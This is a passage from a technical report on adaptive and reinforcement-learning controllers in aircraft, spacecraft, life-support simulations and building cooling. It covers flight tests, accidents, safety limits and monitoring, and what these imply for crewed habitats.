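Here R is the penalty on deflection, the value function is P·x², and γ is the discount factor. The team normally set γ to 0.4, so a penalty three steps ahead counted only 6% as much as an immediate one. A short horizon makes the controller less sensitive to errors in its model.

The learner did have some help from prior knowledge. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) tuned its settings on a detailed simulation of the same Citation, as they describe in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*. A search program looked for the errors in the simulated aircraft that made the controller perform worst. It could shift the centre of gravity by a few centimetres and change the strength of the control surfaces by up to 10%. The team then retuned the controller for the worst case. A jammed rudder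 would make the aircraft differ from the simulation far more than these errors did.

### Probing in the air

A learner whose data come only from operation under its own feedback may be unable to separate F from G, just as the cabin's learner could not separate a from b. For the first 20 to 25 seconds of each trial, the program therefore moved the controls in a fixed pattern, without feedback. For pitch, the team used a standard flight-test pattern called a 3211, in which the elevator steps back and forth for periods in the ratio 3:2:1:1. Mixing long and short steps reveals how the aircraft responds at different frequencies. The program also added a small sine wave to the controller's commands so that the data stayed informative once feedback began.

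At first the team ran the phases one after another. In the first successful trial, the learner fitted its model for 20 seconds and then froze it. It trained its policy for the next 40 seconds, froze that too, and had to follow the target rate for the last 40. From the third trial of August 2023 onwards, the team ran all three phases at the same time after the initial probing.

The sequential schedule never worked for roll. Without correction, a Citation slowly drifts out of level flight, and in one trial the 3211 pattern also pushed it further to one side than to the other, so the error was too large by the time the learner took over. The team switched to symmetrical pulses and shortened both the probing and the training, but then the policy had not settled when the program froze it, and the aircraft again turned away from level flight. They had no schedule that gave the policy time to settle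 before the aircraft drifted too far. Continuous learning eased this problem because the controller could keep improving while it held the aircraft level.

### Results

The first two campaigns had 21 trials, of which 16 met the team's specification and five did not. All five failures occurred under the sequential schedule, and all 11 trials with continuous learning succeeded. A third campaign in December 2023 added 15 trials, including two failures:

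| Trials | Axis | Number | Met the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential learning, November 2022 and August 2023 | Pitch | 7 | 5 |
| Sequential learning, November 2022 and August 2023 | Roll | 3 | 0 |
| Continuous learning, August 2023 | Pitch | 3 | 3 |
| Continuous learning, August 2023 | Roll | 8 | 8 |
| December 2023, flaps and landing gear fixed during the trial | Roll | 9 | 9 |
| December 2023, flaps or landing gear moved during the trial | Roll | 6 | 4 |

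Eleven successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 24%. The continuous trials also came after the team had learned from its mistakes with the probing pattern. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that continuous learning is safer, though Konatala and colleagues suggest that continuous learning may explain the better results.

The specification was also fairly lenient. Oscillation was noted in five of the first 16 successes, and the team had not yet tested requirements for overshoot or how quickly the aircraft should reach its target.

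The December trials are the most relevant to life support, because in six of them the system being controlled changed while the controller was learning. The controller worked when the pilots lowered and raised the landing gear, and all three times they extended the flaps to 15 degrees and retracted them. Both failures came when the pilots went on to 40 degrees. In two other trials, the pilots set the flaps to 40 degrees before the controller started, and it worked with slight oscillation. Konatala and colleagues do not explain the failures, and they count adaptation to new configurations as validated based on other trials. It seems safer to conclude only that the controller adapted to moderate changes in flight but not to the largest one.

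There is good evidence that the controller adapted, rather than being robust enough to fly every configuration with the same policy. When the team compared the policies it had learned in different trials, the parameters differed most between flight with the flaps retracted and flight with them at 40 degrees.

### A model with the wrong sign

In two of the five early failures, the learner's estimate of G had the wrong sign. Suppose the nose is rising 1 degree a second too fast, and each degree of elevator lowers the pitch rate by 2 degrees a second, so the true G is −2. If deflection has no penalty and F·Δx is negligible, the formula reduces to Δδ = −x/G:

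| Estimated G | Elevator command | Resulting error in pitch rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (correct) | +0.5 degrees | 0 |
| −1 (half the true strength) | +1 degree | −1 degree a second |
| +2 (wrong sign) | −0.5 degrees | +2 degrees a second |

An estimate that is half the true value makes the controller overcorrect. If the estimate has the wrong sign, each correction doubles the error.

In the first of these trials, an abnormal elevator command put the Citation into what Konatala and colleagues call an off-nominal flight condition. The model had become unstable after the 3211 pattern ended, and the program froze it with the wrong sign. The value function then also stopped assigning a positive cost to every error, as it must (in the simplified formula, P has to be positive), so a controller minimising the predicted cost could have made some errors larger.

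The next trial succeeded, but the one after that, on the same day, had the wrong sign again. Finding the cause took analysis after the flight.

The team points to noise as a likely reason. At 1,000 updates a second, there is very little motion in each step, so a small measurement error can outweigh it. The sensors for the control surfaces gave only 100 readings a second, and the measurements of the aircraft's angle to the airflow arrived about a tenth of a second late. Fast forgetting may have made this worse. With the standard forgetting factor for pitch, 0.99593, a measurement one second old counts for less than 2% of a new one, so the model would soon lose most of the information from the 3211 pattern.

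Engineers knew the correct sign before take-off, because a positive elevator deflection has to lower the nose on this aircraft. Konatala and colleagues propose penalising estimates with the wrong sign, or running the model at a lower rate. A sign constraint would rule out the most dangerous error while making the controller only slightly more dependent on the aircraft's design. It would not suit a controller meant to survive wiring or sensor faults that reverse a signal, an ability the team lists among the advantages of starting without a model.

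### What protected the crew

Most of the safeguards were outside the learning algorithm. The aircraft flew at 2,000 to 3,650 metres, which gave the pilots height to recover. The learner controlled one axis at a time, while the other control surfaces stayed at their level-flight settings. A computer program generated modest targets to keep the aircraft inside its allotted airspace and limit changes in speed.

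The pilots could also fly without the learner. Cables connect a Citation's yoke and pedals to its control surfaces, and the autopilot motors pull on the same cables through clutches. The crew could engage, disengage and reset the controller from one laptop and view live data on another.

The team introduced the learner in stages. In early trials, only the model learned, and the team compared it with simulations after landing. They then began training the policy too, and finally let the controller follow a target. They had planned to connect the flight computer to a real-time simulation of the aircraft, but the necessary model was not available. Ground tests on the real aircraft confirmed that commands moved the control surfaces in the right direction, but these tests couldn't reveal a sign error that the learner would later make from flight data.

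A "watchdog" display compared the model's predictions with the aircraft's measured motion so that people could step in if the model deteriorated. But prediction error did not reliably indicate whether the controller would work. One pitch trial met the specification despite high prediction error, and one roll trial failed although the model had predicted well. At 1,000 steps a second, an aircraft's motion barely changes between steps, so a model can predict the next step well even with a poor estimate of G. Monitoring the sign of G and the value function directly would have been more useful, and the team recommends monitoring the value function and other parameters in future.

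The algorithm as flown had no limits on the aircraft's state, and it did not use uncertainty about F and G to avoid risky commands. It therefore met the requirement in the 2001 argument for learning during operation, but not the requirement for algorithms that accept limits and model their own uncertainty. Both safeguards had to come from the pilots and the test plan.

The tests also left out much of what a rescue would involve. The team did not test the controller in turbulence or with a failed engine. No pilot gave it commands, so the team did not assess how it would feel to a pilot. The controller could not correct the aircraft's attitude, so it could follow the target rate perfectly and still end a manoeuvre with the wings tilted. It also could not handle large changes in speed or altitude.

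### The X-62A and its safety trips

The US Air Force tests experimental controllers, including AI agents trained by machine learning, on the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. Engineers update the controllers between flights, and a safety pilot is aboard.

According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, software from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits on the aircraft. If the aircraft approaches one, a safety trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Engineers did not change this software when they installed new computers for AI in 2022. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every flight low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

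Gray also said that after a trip, the situation still seems to get worse before it slowly improves. The margin before each limit must therefore cover the recovery too.

In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights against simulated opponents. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers could update the agents with flight data and fly them again within hours, which an official attributed to the safety trips. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that a related programme made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights.

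In 2023 the same programme flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and later moved on to nose-to-nose encounters. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the agents came near a limit or whether the automatic trips ever acted.

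An agent updated between flights still learns with people aboard, since each flight supplies data for the next version. But engineers can inspect and simulate a new version before it flies, which the Citation team could not do with a policy that was a few seconds old. However, an agent updated only on the ground can't learn about a fault that develops in the air.

The approach also depends on how well the simulator matches the aircraft. In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that the agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations before they flew the X-62A with people aboard. According to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), the project also tested algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its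 behaviour in simulation. Such monitoring could reveal a mismatch before the aircraft reached a physical limit.

The tests continued in April 2026. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that agents used live infrared data to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that, in a parallel programme, the school tested enhanced safety rules that stop an autonomous vehicle from breaking limits its users have set. Kohler does not report how well the rules worked.

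By July 2026 the Air Force was also flying AI agents in standard F-16s that it had converted under VENOM, a programme it runs with DARPA, the US defence research agency. A kit connects the agent to the flight controls without changing the aircraft's core software (DARPA, 2026). The pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can take control with a switch. A switch is simple and doesn't depend on the agent's software, but the pilot has to notice a problem in time.

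### The X-15 accident

Controllers that adjust themselves in flight are much older than modern machine learning. In the 1960s, one of NASA's X-15 rocket planes had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. Control surfaces have little effect in the thin air at high altitude and a far stronger effect lower down, so the MH-96 kept changing its gain (the strength of its corrections). It raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared in the control loop, then lowered it, using the oscillation as a measurement, much like a probing signal.

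In 65 test flights, the system made the aircraft easier to handle, especially during re-entry. It was also reliable. Pilots generally didn't notice when an electronic component failed, because redundancy, monitors and the adjustable gain compensated for the failure. This kept the aircraft flying but could leave pilots unaware of a fault, a drawback that safety filters share.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took this X-15 to 266,000 feet, or about 81 kilometres. According to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*, an electrical disturbance during the climb made the aircraft harder to control, and it slowly drifted off its heading. The flight controller on the ground told Adams that he was a little high but in good shape. Fourteen seconds later, Adams reported that the aircraft felt "squirrelly", and 22 seconds after that he reported a spin.

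Adams came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. Its gain stayed too high for the thickening air. After another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed.

Accounts differ on how much the adaptive controller was to blame. A caption from Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), a later NASA review, also examines the electrical and other failures and the interactions between the people and the automatic systems. The spin came before the violent oscillation, which supports this wider explanation. But the controller's behaviour mattered most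 after Adams had recovered from the spin and needed the aircraft to respond.

Dennehy and colleagues describe the accident as the only one in aerospace flight, as of 2014, to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. There had been few such vehicles by then.

### Limiters on NASA's F-15 and F/A-18

In the 2000s, NASA tested an adaptive controller on a modified F-15. A neural network learned in flight to add corrections to a conventional controller, while researchers simulated damage, for example by locking one of the horizontal tail surfaces. To guard against bad corrections, engineers used a "floating limiter", which placed a window around the network's output that could move only slowly. If the network's command jumped outside the window, the limiter held the command at the edge. If the command stayed outside for too long, the aircraft returned to its conventional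 controller.

A floating limiter allows large corrections as long as they build up gradually. This suits a network learning to compensate for lasting damage, and it gives the pilot time to react if the network is going wrong. It would not stop a slow drift towards a bad policy, so the aircraft also needs fixed limits.

NASA later flew simpler adaptive controllers, with only a few adjustable parameters, on an F/A-18. In 2013 it used the same aircraft to test an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket. The rocket's controller multiplies the gain of a conventional controller by a factor that rises when the vehicle strays from its intended motion and falls when unwanted oscillation appears. Fixed bounds on the factor keep the gain within a range that engineers analysed beforehand. It can therefore correct only a limited range of faults, whereas the Citation's controller could in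 principle learn to fly any controllable aircraft.

### What carries over to a cabin

The flights support the 2001 argument's case for external limits more than any other part of it. The X-62A's safety trips did not depend on the agents behaving correctly, so engineers could change the agents within hours.

In a cabin, even a simple command limit would help against the kind of error that upset the Citation. Suppose a learner has the wrong sign for the fan's effect, so it slows the fan whenever carbon dioxide rises. With a clean scrubber and the crew at their average output, carbon dioxide pressure would climb from 2.0 to 2.5 mmHg in 41 minutes if the fan stopped. If engineers kept the fan from running below 30%, the climb would take about 130 minutes. With a minimum of 40%, the pressure would level off at 2.5 mmHg. A clogged scrubber would need a higher minimum.

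The flights also show how easily people can monitor the wrong quantity. The Citation's display showed prediction errors when the fault was in G, and the ground controller talked to Adams about altitude when the problem was heading. A cabin monitor should therefore check the model's assumptions that would be most dangerous if wrong, as well as the air. For the fan, it should check that pressure falls when the speed goes up.

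There is much less flight evidence for uncertainty models. None of the published accounts of these aircraft describes a learner that held back because its model was uncertain. A bound on G could have warned the Citation's crew. If the estimate were −2 with a standard deviation of 1, a confidence multiplier of 3 would give a range from −5 to +1. The sign would still be in doubt, so the program should continue probing or leave the pilots in control. The bound would have to allow for sensor delays and noise, or it might be too narrow to include the true value. Research on this is under way at Delft, where *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia, 2026) addresses the problem for the same type of aircraft.

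Time is the main difference between the two settings. The Citation's computer had one millisecond for each step, whereas a cabin controller that acts every six minutes usually leaves time for a person to check its commands. But a crew on the way to Mars would have to manage with a failing controller for months, while a pilot can land within the hour.

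## Trials in life support and indoor climate control

NASA has run life support automatically with people inside, and researchers have let controllers learn to run it in simulation, but nobody appears to have combined the two. The closest example on the ground is the cooling of occupied buildings, where a controller has learned for months while in service.

### The 91-day chamber test

The hand-coded software that prompted the 2001 argument ran in the last of four crewed chamber tests at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Packham reports in *The Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project* that crews spent more than two person-years sealed in the chambers between 1995 and 1997.

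*Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) describes the 91-day test. Two men and two women lived in a thirty-foot chamber. Machines recycled the air for three of them, and wheat in a ten-foot chamber recycled it for the fourth. The software moved oxygen and carbon dioxide among the two chambers, an airlock and several pressurised tanks, and scheduled planting, harvesting and the burning of waste.

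The software had three layers. The lowest operated valves and read sensors, the middle one picked from a library of written procedures, and the top one planned ahead. If a procedure failed, the middle layer tried alternatives, and if those failed too, it put the equipment into a safe state. The crew had to step in only when something exceptional or new happened.

The 73 days of operation are good evidence that fixed rules can control the air for four people for that long. They are weaker evidence about a three-year mission, because far more of the equipment would wear out.

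The same team later automated a water recycling system with about 200 sensors and actuators, which ran around the clock for 16 months. Volunteers supplied urine and washing water, but nobody lived in the system. To save money, the engineers accepted pumps that did not report their speed. The software could detect whether a pump had responded to a command only from the pressure in the tubes, three to five minutes later. The engineers first checked that the pressure could not build up dangerously in that time. A learning controller would need the same check before each kind of trial.

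### Learning on a simulated crew

Neither system learned, so Kortenkamp and colleagues built a simple simulation to test whether a controller could learn. Every simulated hour, the controller divided energy among the air, water and food processes, set the crew's activity level, and decided whether to draw on stored supplies. Its goal was either to keep the mission going as long as possible or to maximise the crew's output of "science".

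The first trials used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the total reward expected from each action in each state. The results varied widely. One run lasted 38 hours after 6,000 practice steps, while another lasted only 23 hours after 20,000. Other trials used a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate plans, keeps the best and recombines them. The first version had to repeat one setting every hour, but a later version could plan a sequence of different settings.

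| Controller | Longest mission (hours) | Most science (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, first version | 38 | 322 |
| Genetic algorithm, one repeated setting | 31 | 184 |
| Simple rule: use the stores first | 56 | 324 |
| Genetic algorithm, many steps | 702 | more than 1,800 |
| Q-learning, redesigned | 176 | 910 |

A rule that anyone could have written in a minute beat both of the first learners. The multi-step algorithm then lasted more than twelve times as long as the rule. (The 2001 paper once gives its result as 700 days, but 702 one-hour steps are about 29 days.)

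The rules of the simulation explain both numbers. Four people normally received 4 units of air an hour, and at most activity levels 95% of it came back to be cleaned and used again. Without a refill, the supply after 27 hours was

4 × 0.95^27 ≈ 1 unit

The crew needed at least one unit of air, a quarter of the normal supply. The simulation ended the mission only after the air had been below that minimum for more than three hours, so a full supply lasted 31 hours. The air store held 100 units, enough for 25 refills. The simple rule used all 25 in the first 25 hours, when the air was still plentiful, and the mission ended 31 hours later, at hour 56. The genetic algorithm waited until the air was almost down to the minimum before each refill, about every 27 hours. Its store ran out at hour 671, and the mission ended at hour 702.

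### Why 702 hours is a warning

The designers had written a rule for the loss of the crew but none for a shortage of air. The algorithm therefore treated a quarter of the normal air supply as no worse than a full one, and kept returning to it because that made the stores last longest.

Most of the learner's gain depended on a limit that was set too low. If the designers had required at least half the normal air supply, the learner would have needed a refill every 13 hours, and the store would have lasted about 325 hours instead of 671. An engineer who saw only the headline figure of 702 hours might wrongly conclude that the learner had found a much better way to run a habitat.

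The plan also left almost no margin. If one refill had come four hours late, the mission would have ended. The algorithm had produced a fixed timetable that did not adjust to how much air was left, which worked because the simulation contained no random events. In a real habitat, a stuck valve or an hour of hard exercise would upset the timetable.

The learners also lost the simulated crew many times during training. In one series, Q-learning took about 10,000 steps and its best missions lasted 38 hours, which suggests more than 250 lost crews. The first genetic algorithm scored each candidate plan by running it until the crew was lost. It started with 100 candidates, so it lost 100 crews in the first round alone. These losses are harmless in a simulation, but they rule out both methods, as tested, for learning from scratch with people aboard.

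Another problem is that the redesigned Q-learner got worse with practice. Kortenkamp and colleagues gave it a better description of the habitat's state and limited its decisions to whether to use each store. It kept the crew alive for 176 hours after about 5,200 steps, but for only 49 hours after about 7,100. A controller that deteriorates in this way cannot meet the 2001 requirement that every adaptation stay within guaranteed margins, however well its best version performs.

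### Larger simulations

Members of the same group moved on to BioSim, a fuller simulation that included power, waste, crops and crew. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Control Life Support Systems*, Klein, Subramanian and colleagues (2004) report that their learner outperformed a controller designed by an expert, using non-obvious strategies that exploited nonlinearities in the simulation. A comparison inside BioSim cannot show whether a real habitat has the same nonlinearities. If it does, the strategies are a useful discovery, but if the nonlinearities are side effects of how programmers simplified the equipment, the strategies could fail when a crew depends on them.

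*Reinforcement learning in the control of a simulated life support system*, a Texas Tech University thesis, tested a learner that ran only the water recovery system in BioSim, with noisy sensors and equipment that did not always respond as commanded. Missions lasted nearly 450 days and ended for reasons other than a water shortage. This result is more convincing than the 702 hours because the learner had to cope with random disturbances. It also shows that controlling one subsystem achieves little on its own, since the simulated crew was still lost.

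*Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019) reviews these studies and some later Japanese work. Between 2010 and 2015, Nakane and colleagues combined an automatic scheduler with several lower-level reinforcement learners that controlled the subsystems. The learners could do most of their learning during operation, but they needed to practice for emergencies beforehand. When a subsystem failed in simulation, the combined controller adapted after a delay.

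### The crewed trial that was planned

Kortenkamp and colleagues' ultimate goal was to go beyond simulation by adding adaptive control to BIO-Plex and experimenting with a human crew inside. *Bioregenerative Planetary Life Support Systems Test Complex (BIO-Plex)* (1999) describes the facility, which was then being developed for long crewed tests. NASA scheduled crewed tests of 120 days in 2003, 240 days in 2005 and 425 days starting in 2007.

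The experiment probably never took place. Jones's history mentions preliminary designs from 2003 for BIO-Plex's control system, but no crewed test there. NASA's Advanced Life Support Program had been building the facility, and the Moon Society's *NASA has ended all funding for Biological “Advanced Life Support”* reports that the agency stopped funding the biological part of that work.

Interest in automation had also faded. NASA's 2004 specification required the space station's water recovery system to detect, isolate and recover from its own faults. The agency deleted this requirement two years later because it was too difficult to implement. As of 2019, the station's life support still relied on conventional controllers for each machine, with no advanced control above them.

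One reason, according to Jones, is that carmakers have improved their automation over decades and about a billion vehicles, while NASA has had one operating recycling system, in orbit, where it is hard to reach. The station's machines also broke down often enough that reliability mattered more than advanced control. In 2003 Boulanger and Jones had already gone further, arguing that simple low-level controllers were adequate for life support and that advanced ones added complexity without a clear gain in reliability. This is a serious objection to the 2001 argument, especially for large chambers, where the air acts as a buffer and gives a simple controller time to respond. It is weaker for habitats with small stores and tightly linked recycling, which Jones agrees would need more capable control.

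### Learned control in space since 2025

As of late 2026, there is no known trial in which a controller learned to run life support with a crew aboard. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 papers in six areas, which did not include life support. The search covered work on spacecraft, landers and rovers, so it may have missed habitat studies. In the six areas, only three papers reported tests in orbit, and those came from two demonstrations. The review describes continual updating of a policy during operation as a separate direction for research.

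Recent work on life support gives machine learning a more modest role. *Space AI* (2025) argues that machine learning is most credible for forecasting demand, spotting abnormal trends and recommending actions inside a conservative control system. *Bayesian thermal digital twin for a space habitat* (2026) cites one example, a machine-learning framework by Ibrahim, Eshima and colleagues for responding to anomalies in a deep-space habitat's life support.

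In one of the two orbital demonstrations, on 27 May 2025, a learned controller flew Astrobee inside the crewed space station. Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm wide that moves with fans. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, 2025) trained the controller entirely in simulation, varying the robot's destination and mass so that the controller would tolerate differences between the simulation and the station. They then tested it in NASA's simulator and on a ground copy of the robot, which floated on air across a granite table.

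In about seven minutes, Astrobee completed eight manoeuvres, including two attempts to dock. During the first attempt, its position error exceeded the limit, so the software automatically returned control to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator started the second attempt, which succeeded. The cause of the failure is uncertain, but the team suspects that the robot misjudged its position.

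This is an example of the Simplex arrangement. GovCIO Media & Research's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space* adds that training also penalised high speeds, which made the robot move more slowly. Kenneth Stewart, one of the researchers, told the outlet there are no good ways to prove mathematically that such algorithms work correctly.

Astrobee's policy did not change in flight, so the test provides little evidence about learning in service. Nobody aboard depended on the robot, either. The learned controller met the criteria for success in the undocking manoeuvre but was less accurate than the standard one. In the other demonstration, on the small, uncrewed InnoCube satellite, a policy trained in simulation pointed the satellite to within one degree on each axis in all seven trials, while the standard controller did so in three of seven.

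### Cooling occupied buildings

The best evidence about controllers that learn with people present comes from air conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. One site was a university campus, and the other contained shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Earlier live trials had been smaller, covering a single room, one floor of an office building, or the hot water of 20 houses.

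The learner, called BCOOLER, ran each site's chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the air. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as target temperatures and which equipment to run. Conventional controllers then worked towards those targets. The learner retrained every day on the data collected so far, so its policy kept changing while people were in the buildings.

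At each step it followed this procedure:

1. Generate up to 100,000 possible commands that satisfy 59 limits on the settings themselves.
2. Use a group of neural networks to predict the energy each command would use and its effect on 24 limited quantities in the plant.
3. Discard every command that might break one of those limits.
4. Usually pick the remaining command with the lowest energy use on a cautious estimate. Occasionally explore, favouring commands that could turn out to use very little energy.

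If the prediction for a limited quantity is μ, its standard deviation is σ and the limit is u, a command passes the third step only if

μ + α·σ ≤ u

where α does the same job as the confidence multiplier β. For energy, the learner uses μ + α·σ in normal operation and μ − α·σ when it explores. Suppose α is 1, and two commands have passed the limits. One should use 500 kW with a standard deviation of 10, the other 520 kW with a standard deviation of 50. The cautious estimates are 510 and 570 kW, so the learner normally picks the first command. When it explores, the estimates are 490 and 470 kW, so it is more likely to try the second.

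BCOOLER therefore had both features that a learning algorithm needs under the 2001 argument, limits set by engineers and a model of its own uncertainty. Exploration never bypassed the limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that control went back to the building's existing rules if no command was acceptable. The building management system also had its own safety checks and could alter a command before it reached the equipment.

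BCOOLER lacked the guaranteed margins. Its 59 limits on settings were certain to hold because the program could check them in advance, but the other 24, which applied to future measurements, held only if the networks predicted correctly. Luo and colleagues considered a firm guarantee on future measurements impossible, and the sites could tolerate small violations. BCOOLER respected these limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Occasional violations are acceptable when they affect shoppers' comfort, but they would not be acceptable for the air in a sealed cabin.

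### What the building trials found

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and the conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the team compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. They excluded the first two hours after each changeover so that one controller's decisions would not affect the other's score. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use site. The conventional controller had been retuned before the trials, so the saving over an ordinary plant's controller might be larger.

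The savings grew as the trials went on. Learning from more data may have helped, but the team also fixed software during the trials, and cooler autumn weather gave the learner more opportunities to save energy. The team could not run a copy with learning turned off for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the saving came from learning in service.

The trials provide practical evidence that passive data can be inadequate for training a controller. The conventional controller had left almost a year of records, but many of its settings had hardly changed. Networks trained on those records often predicted energy use from the weather and demand alone. Their predictions were accurate for the past but useless for choosing settings. The team eventually trained only on BCOOLER's own data, even though they had about ten times as much from the conventional controller.

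They also wrote tests of whether a model had learned what any engineer would expect, for example that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy. They came to decide whether to use a new model mainly by its score on these tests. Such a test can catch the kind of sign error that upset the Citation.

Writing down the limits proved difficult. Building managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Some combinations of limits left the learner with no permitted command. In other cases, the conventional controller was taking actions that BCOOLER was not allowed to take. The team worked with Trane to relax limits until the behaviour made sense. This is reasonable for a chiller, but each relaxation is a safety decision, and on a spacecraft it would need the same scrutiny as a change to the controller.

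The team used hand-written rules, rather than the learning controller, to decide how many chillers to run. Chillers must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A cabin designer could also use such rules for slow or irreversible choices, such as when to open a canister of absorbent.

Chiller plants also change in the ways Kortenkamp and colleagues expected habitats to change. Dirt and mineral deposits gradually reduce their efficiency, and cleaning restores it at once. Temperature sensor readings drift, then jump when someone recalibrates the sensors. BCOOLER learned to compensate for some of the sensor errors. However, the two trials lasted just three months each and needed close attention from engineers throughout.

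### A vehicle's air conditioning

A learner that can explore without a model of the system it controls would suit a cabin where something has just changed. In *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) tested such a learner on the heat pump that cools an electric vehicle's cabin. The learner adjusted one target temperature in the refrigerant loop to get the most cooling from the least power. It had to keep the refrigerant's pressure below a limit that protects the compressor.

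The method starts from a setting known to be safe and tries a small step in each direction to find out which one raises the pressure. A Gaussian process then suggests which settings are uncertain and might still be better than the best one so far. To control the approach to the limit, the method uses a variant of a barrier function, B, that grows as the pressure nears it:

step size = 30 / B

In the simulated test, B reached 170 when the pressure was 1 bar below the limit. By then the steps had shrunk to about 0.18 °C, and the search stopped after 18 trials and an hour and a half. Random exploration took 25 trials, and a method that always tried the most uncertain setting took 22. Both broke the pressure limit.

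Garg and colleagues then tested the method on a real vehicle, on a test bench inside a climate chamber at 35 °C. They set the pressure limit at 21 bar and then at 19. In both cases, the learner stayed within the limit and came within 2% of the best possible performance. It kept further from the high-pressure settings under the 19-bar limit.

The method's safety depends on choosing the number 30 well, since a larger value could make a step exceed the limit. The method also assumes that pressure moves steadily in one direction as the setting changes, and that the weather and cooling demand stay constant during the search. A climate chamber can hold these conditions steady for an hour and a half, but they change when a car is in traffic. The bench tests involved no passengers, and the limit protected a machine. Garg and colleagues describe their work as a step towards vehicles that learn on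 the road.

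## What the presence of people changes

If the vehicle on the test bench had carried passengers, engineers would have added limits on temperature and fresh air. They would also have faced questions that they could not settle by making the limits stricter.

### A crew cannot be restarted

When a simulated crew died in the 2001 habitat simulation, the program started a new mission. A real crew on the space station can return to Earth within hours, but a crew on the way to Mars cannot leave, so any rescue has to happen on board.

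The Apollo 13 crew could not leave either, but NASA recounts that engineers on the ground worked out how to adapt the spare canisters and told the astronauts what to do. That advice took little more than a second to reach them near the Moon, while a Mars crew might wait 40 minutes for an answer.

The crew's bodies do not reset between trials. Full fan speed can clear the example cabin's air in about half an hour, but the astronauts carry their exposure into the next trial. Suppose a learner finds a fan speed that holds the cabin at 2.58 mmHg of carbon dioxide, the recoverable limit. A safety filter would allow this indefinitely. But the seven-day average has to stay below 2.5 mmHg to keep headaches rare. If the crew spent the previous week at 2.0 mmHg, the average passes 2.5 after

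7 × (2.5 − 2.0) / (2.58 − 2.0) ≈ 6 days

A learner that treats each night as a fresh episode would miss this, unless engineers include the running average in the state it tracks.

Engineers should hold a planned trial to NASA's long-term limits for air contaminants, even if it lasts only an hour. These limits are stricter than the one-hour and 24-hour limits and aim to protect the crew fully. The short-term limits permit minor, reversible effects such as mild irritation because they are meant for accidents.

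### Occupants are part of the plant

Crew members do some things regardless of the controller, such as sleeping at night. But they also react to what it does, for example by covering a draughty vent or putting off exercise when the air feels stale.

*Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya and Liu, 2022) studies a simulated robot that shares a space with a simulated person. The robot is uncertain about how the person moves regardless of the robot ("intrinsic" uncertainty) and how the person responds to it ("interactive" uncertainty). It can seek out situations where its model is uncertain, avoid them, or ignore the uncertainty.

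With only intrinsic uncertainty, the robot learned equally well under all three strategies because its movements did not affect what it could observe. With interactive uncertainty, the robot that sought uncertainty learned a much better model than the one that ignored it. But it also stayed close to the person, and its safety controller had to intervene an average of 19.7 times in 100 steps, compared with 6.3 for the robot that ignored uncertainty and 0.9 for the one that avoided it. The robot that avoided uncertainty moved away from the person, so it learned little about its own effect.

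In the cabin, the learner can find out when the crew plan to exercise from their calendar, but not by experimenting with the fan. Fan trials can show how the crew react to the fan, but then they test the crew as well as the scrubber. Suppose a slower fan is quieter, and two of the four astronauts go to bed early whenever the learner slows it. By NASA's figures, the crew's carbon dioxide output drops from 173 to 141 g an hour, and the learner wrongly attributes the difference to the scrubber. Repeating the trial doesn't average out this error, because the crew react the same way each time. The error becomes dangerous on the first night when everyone has to stay up and work.

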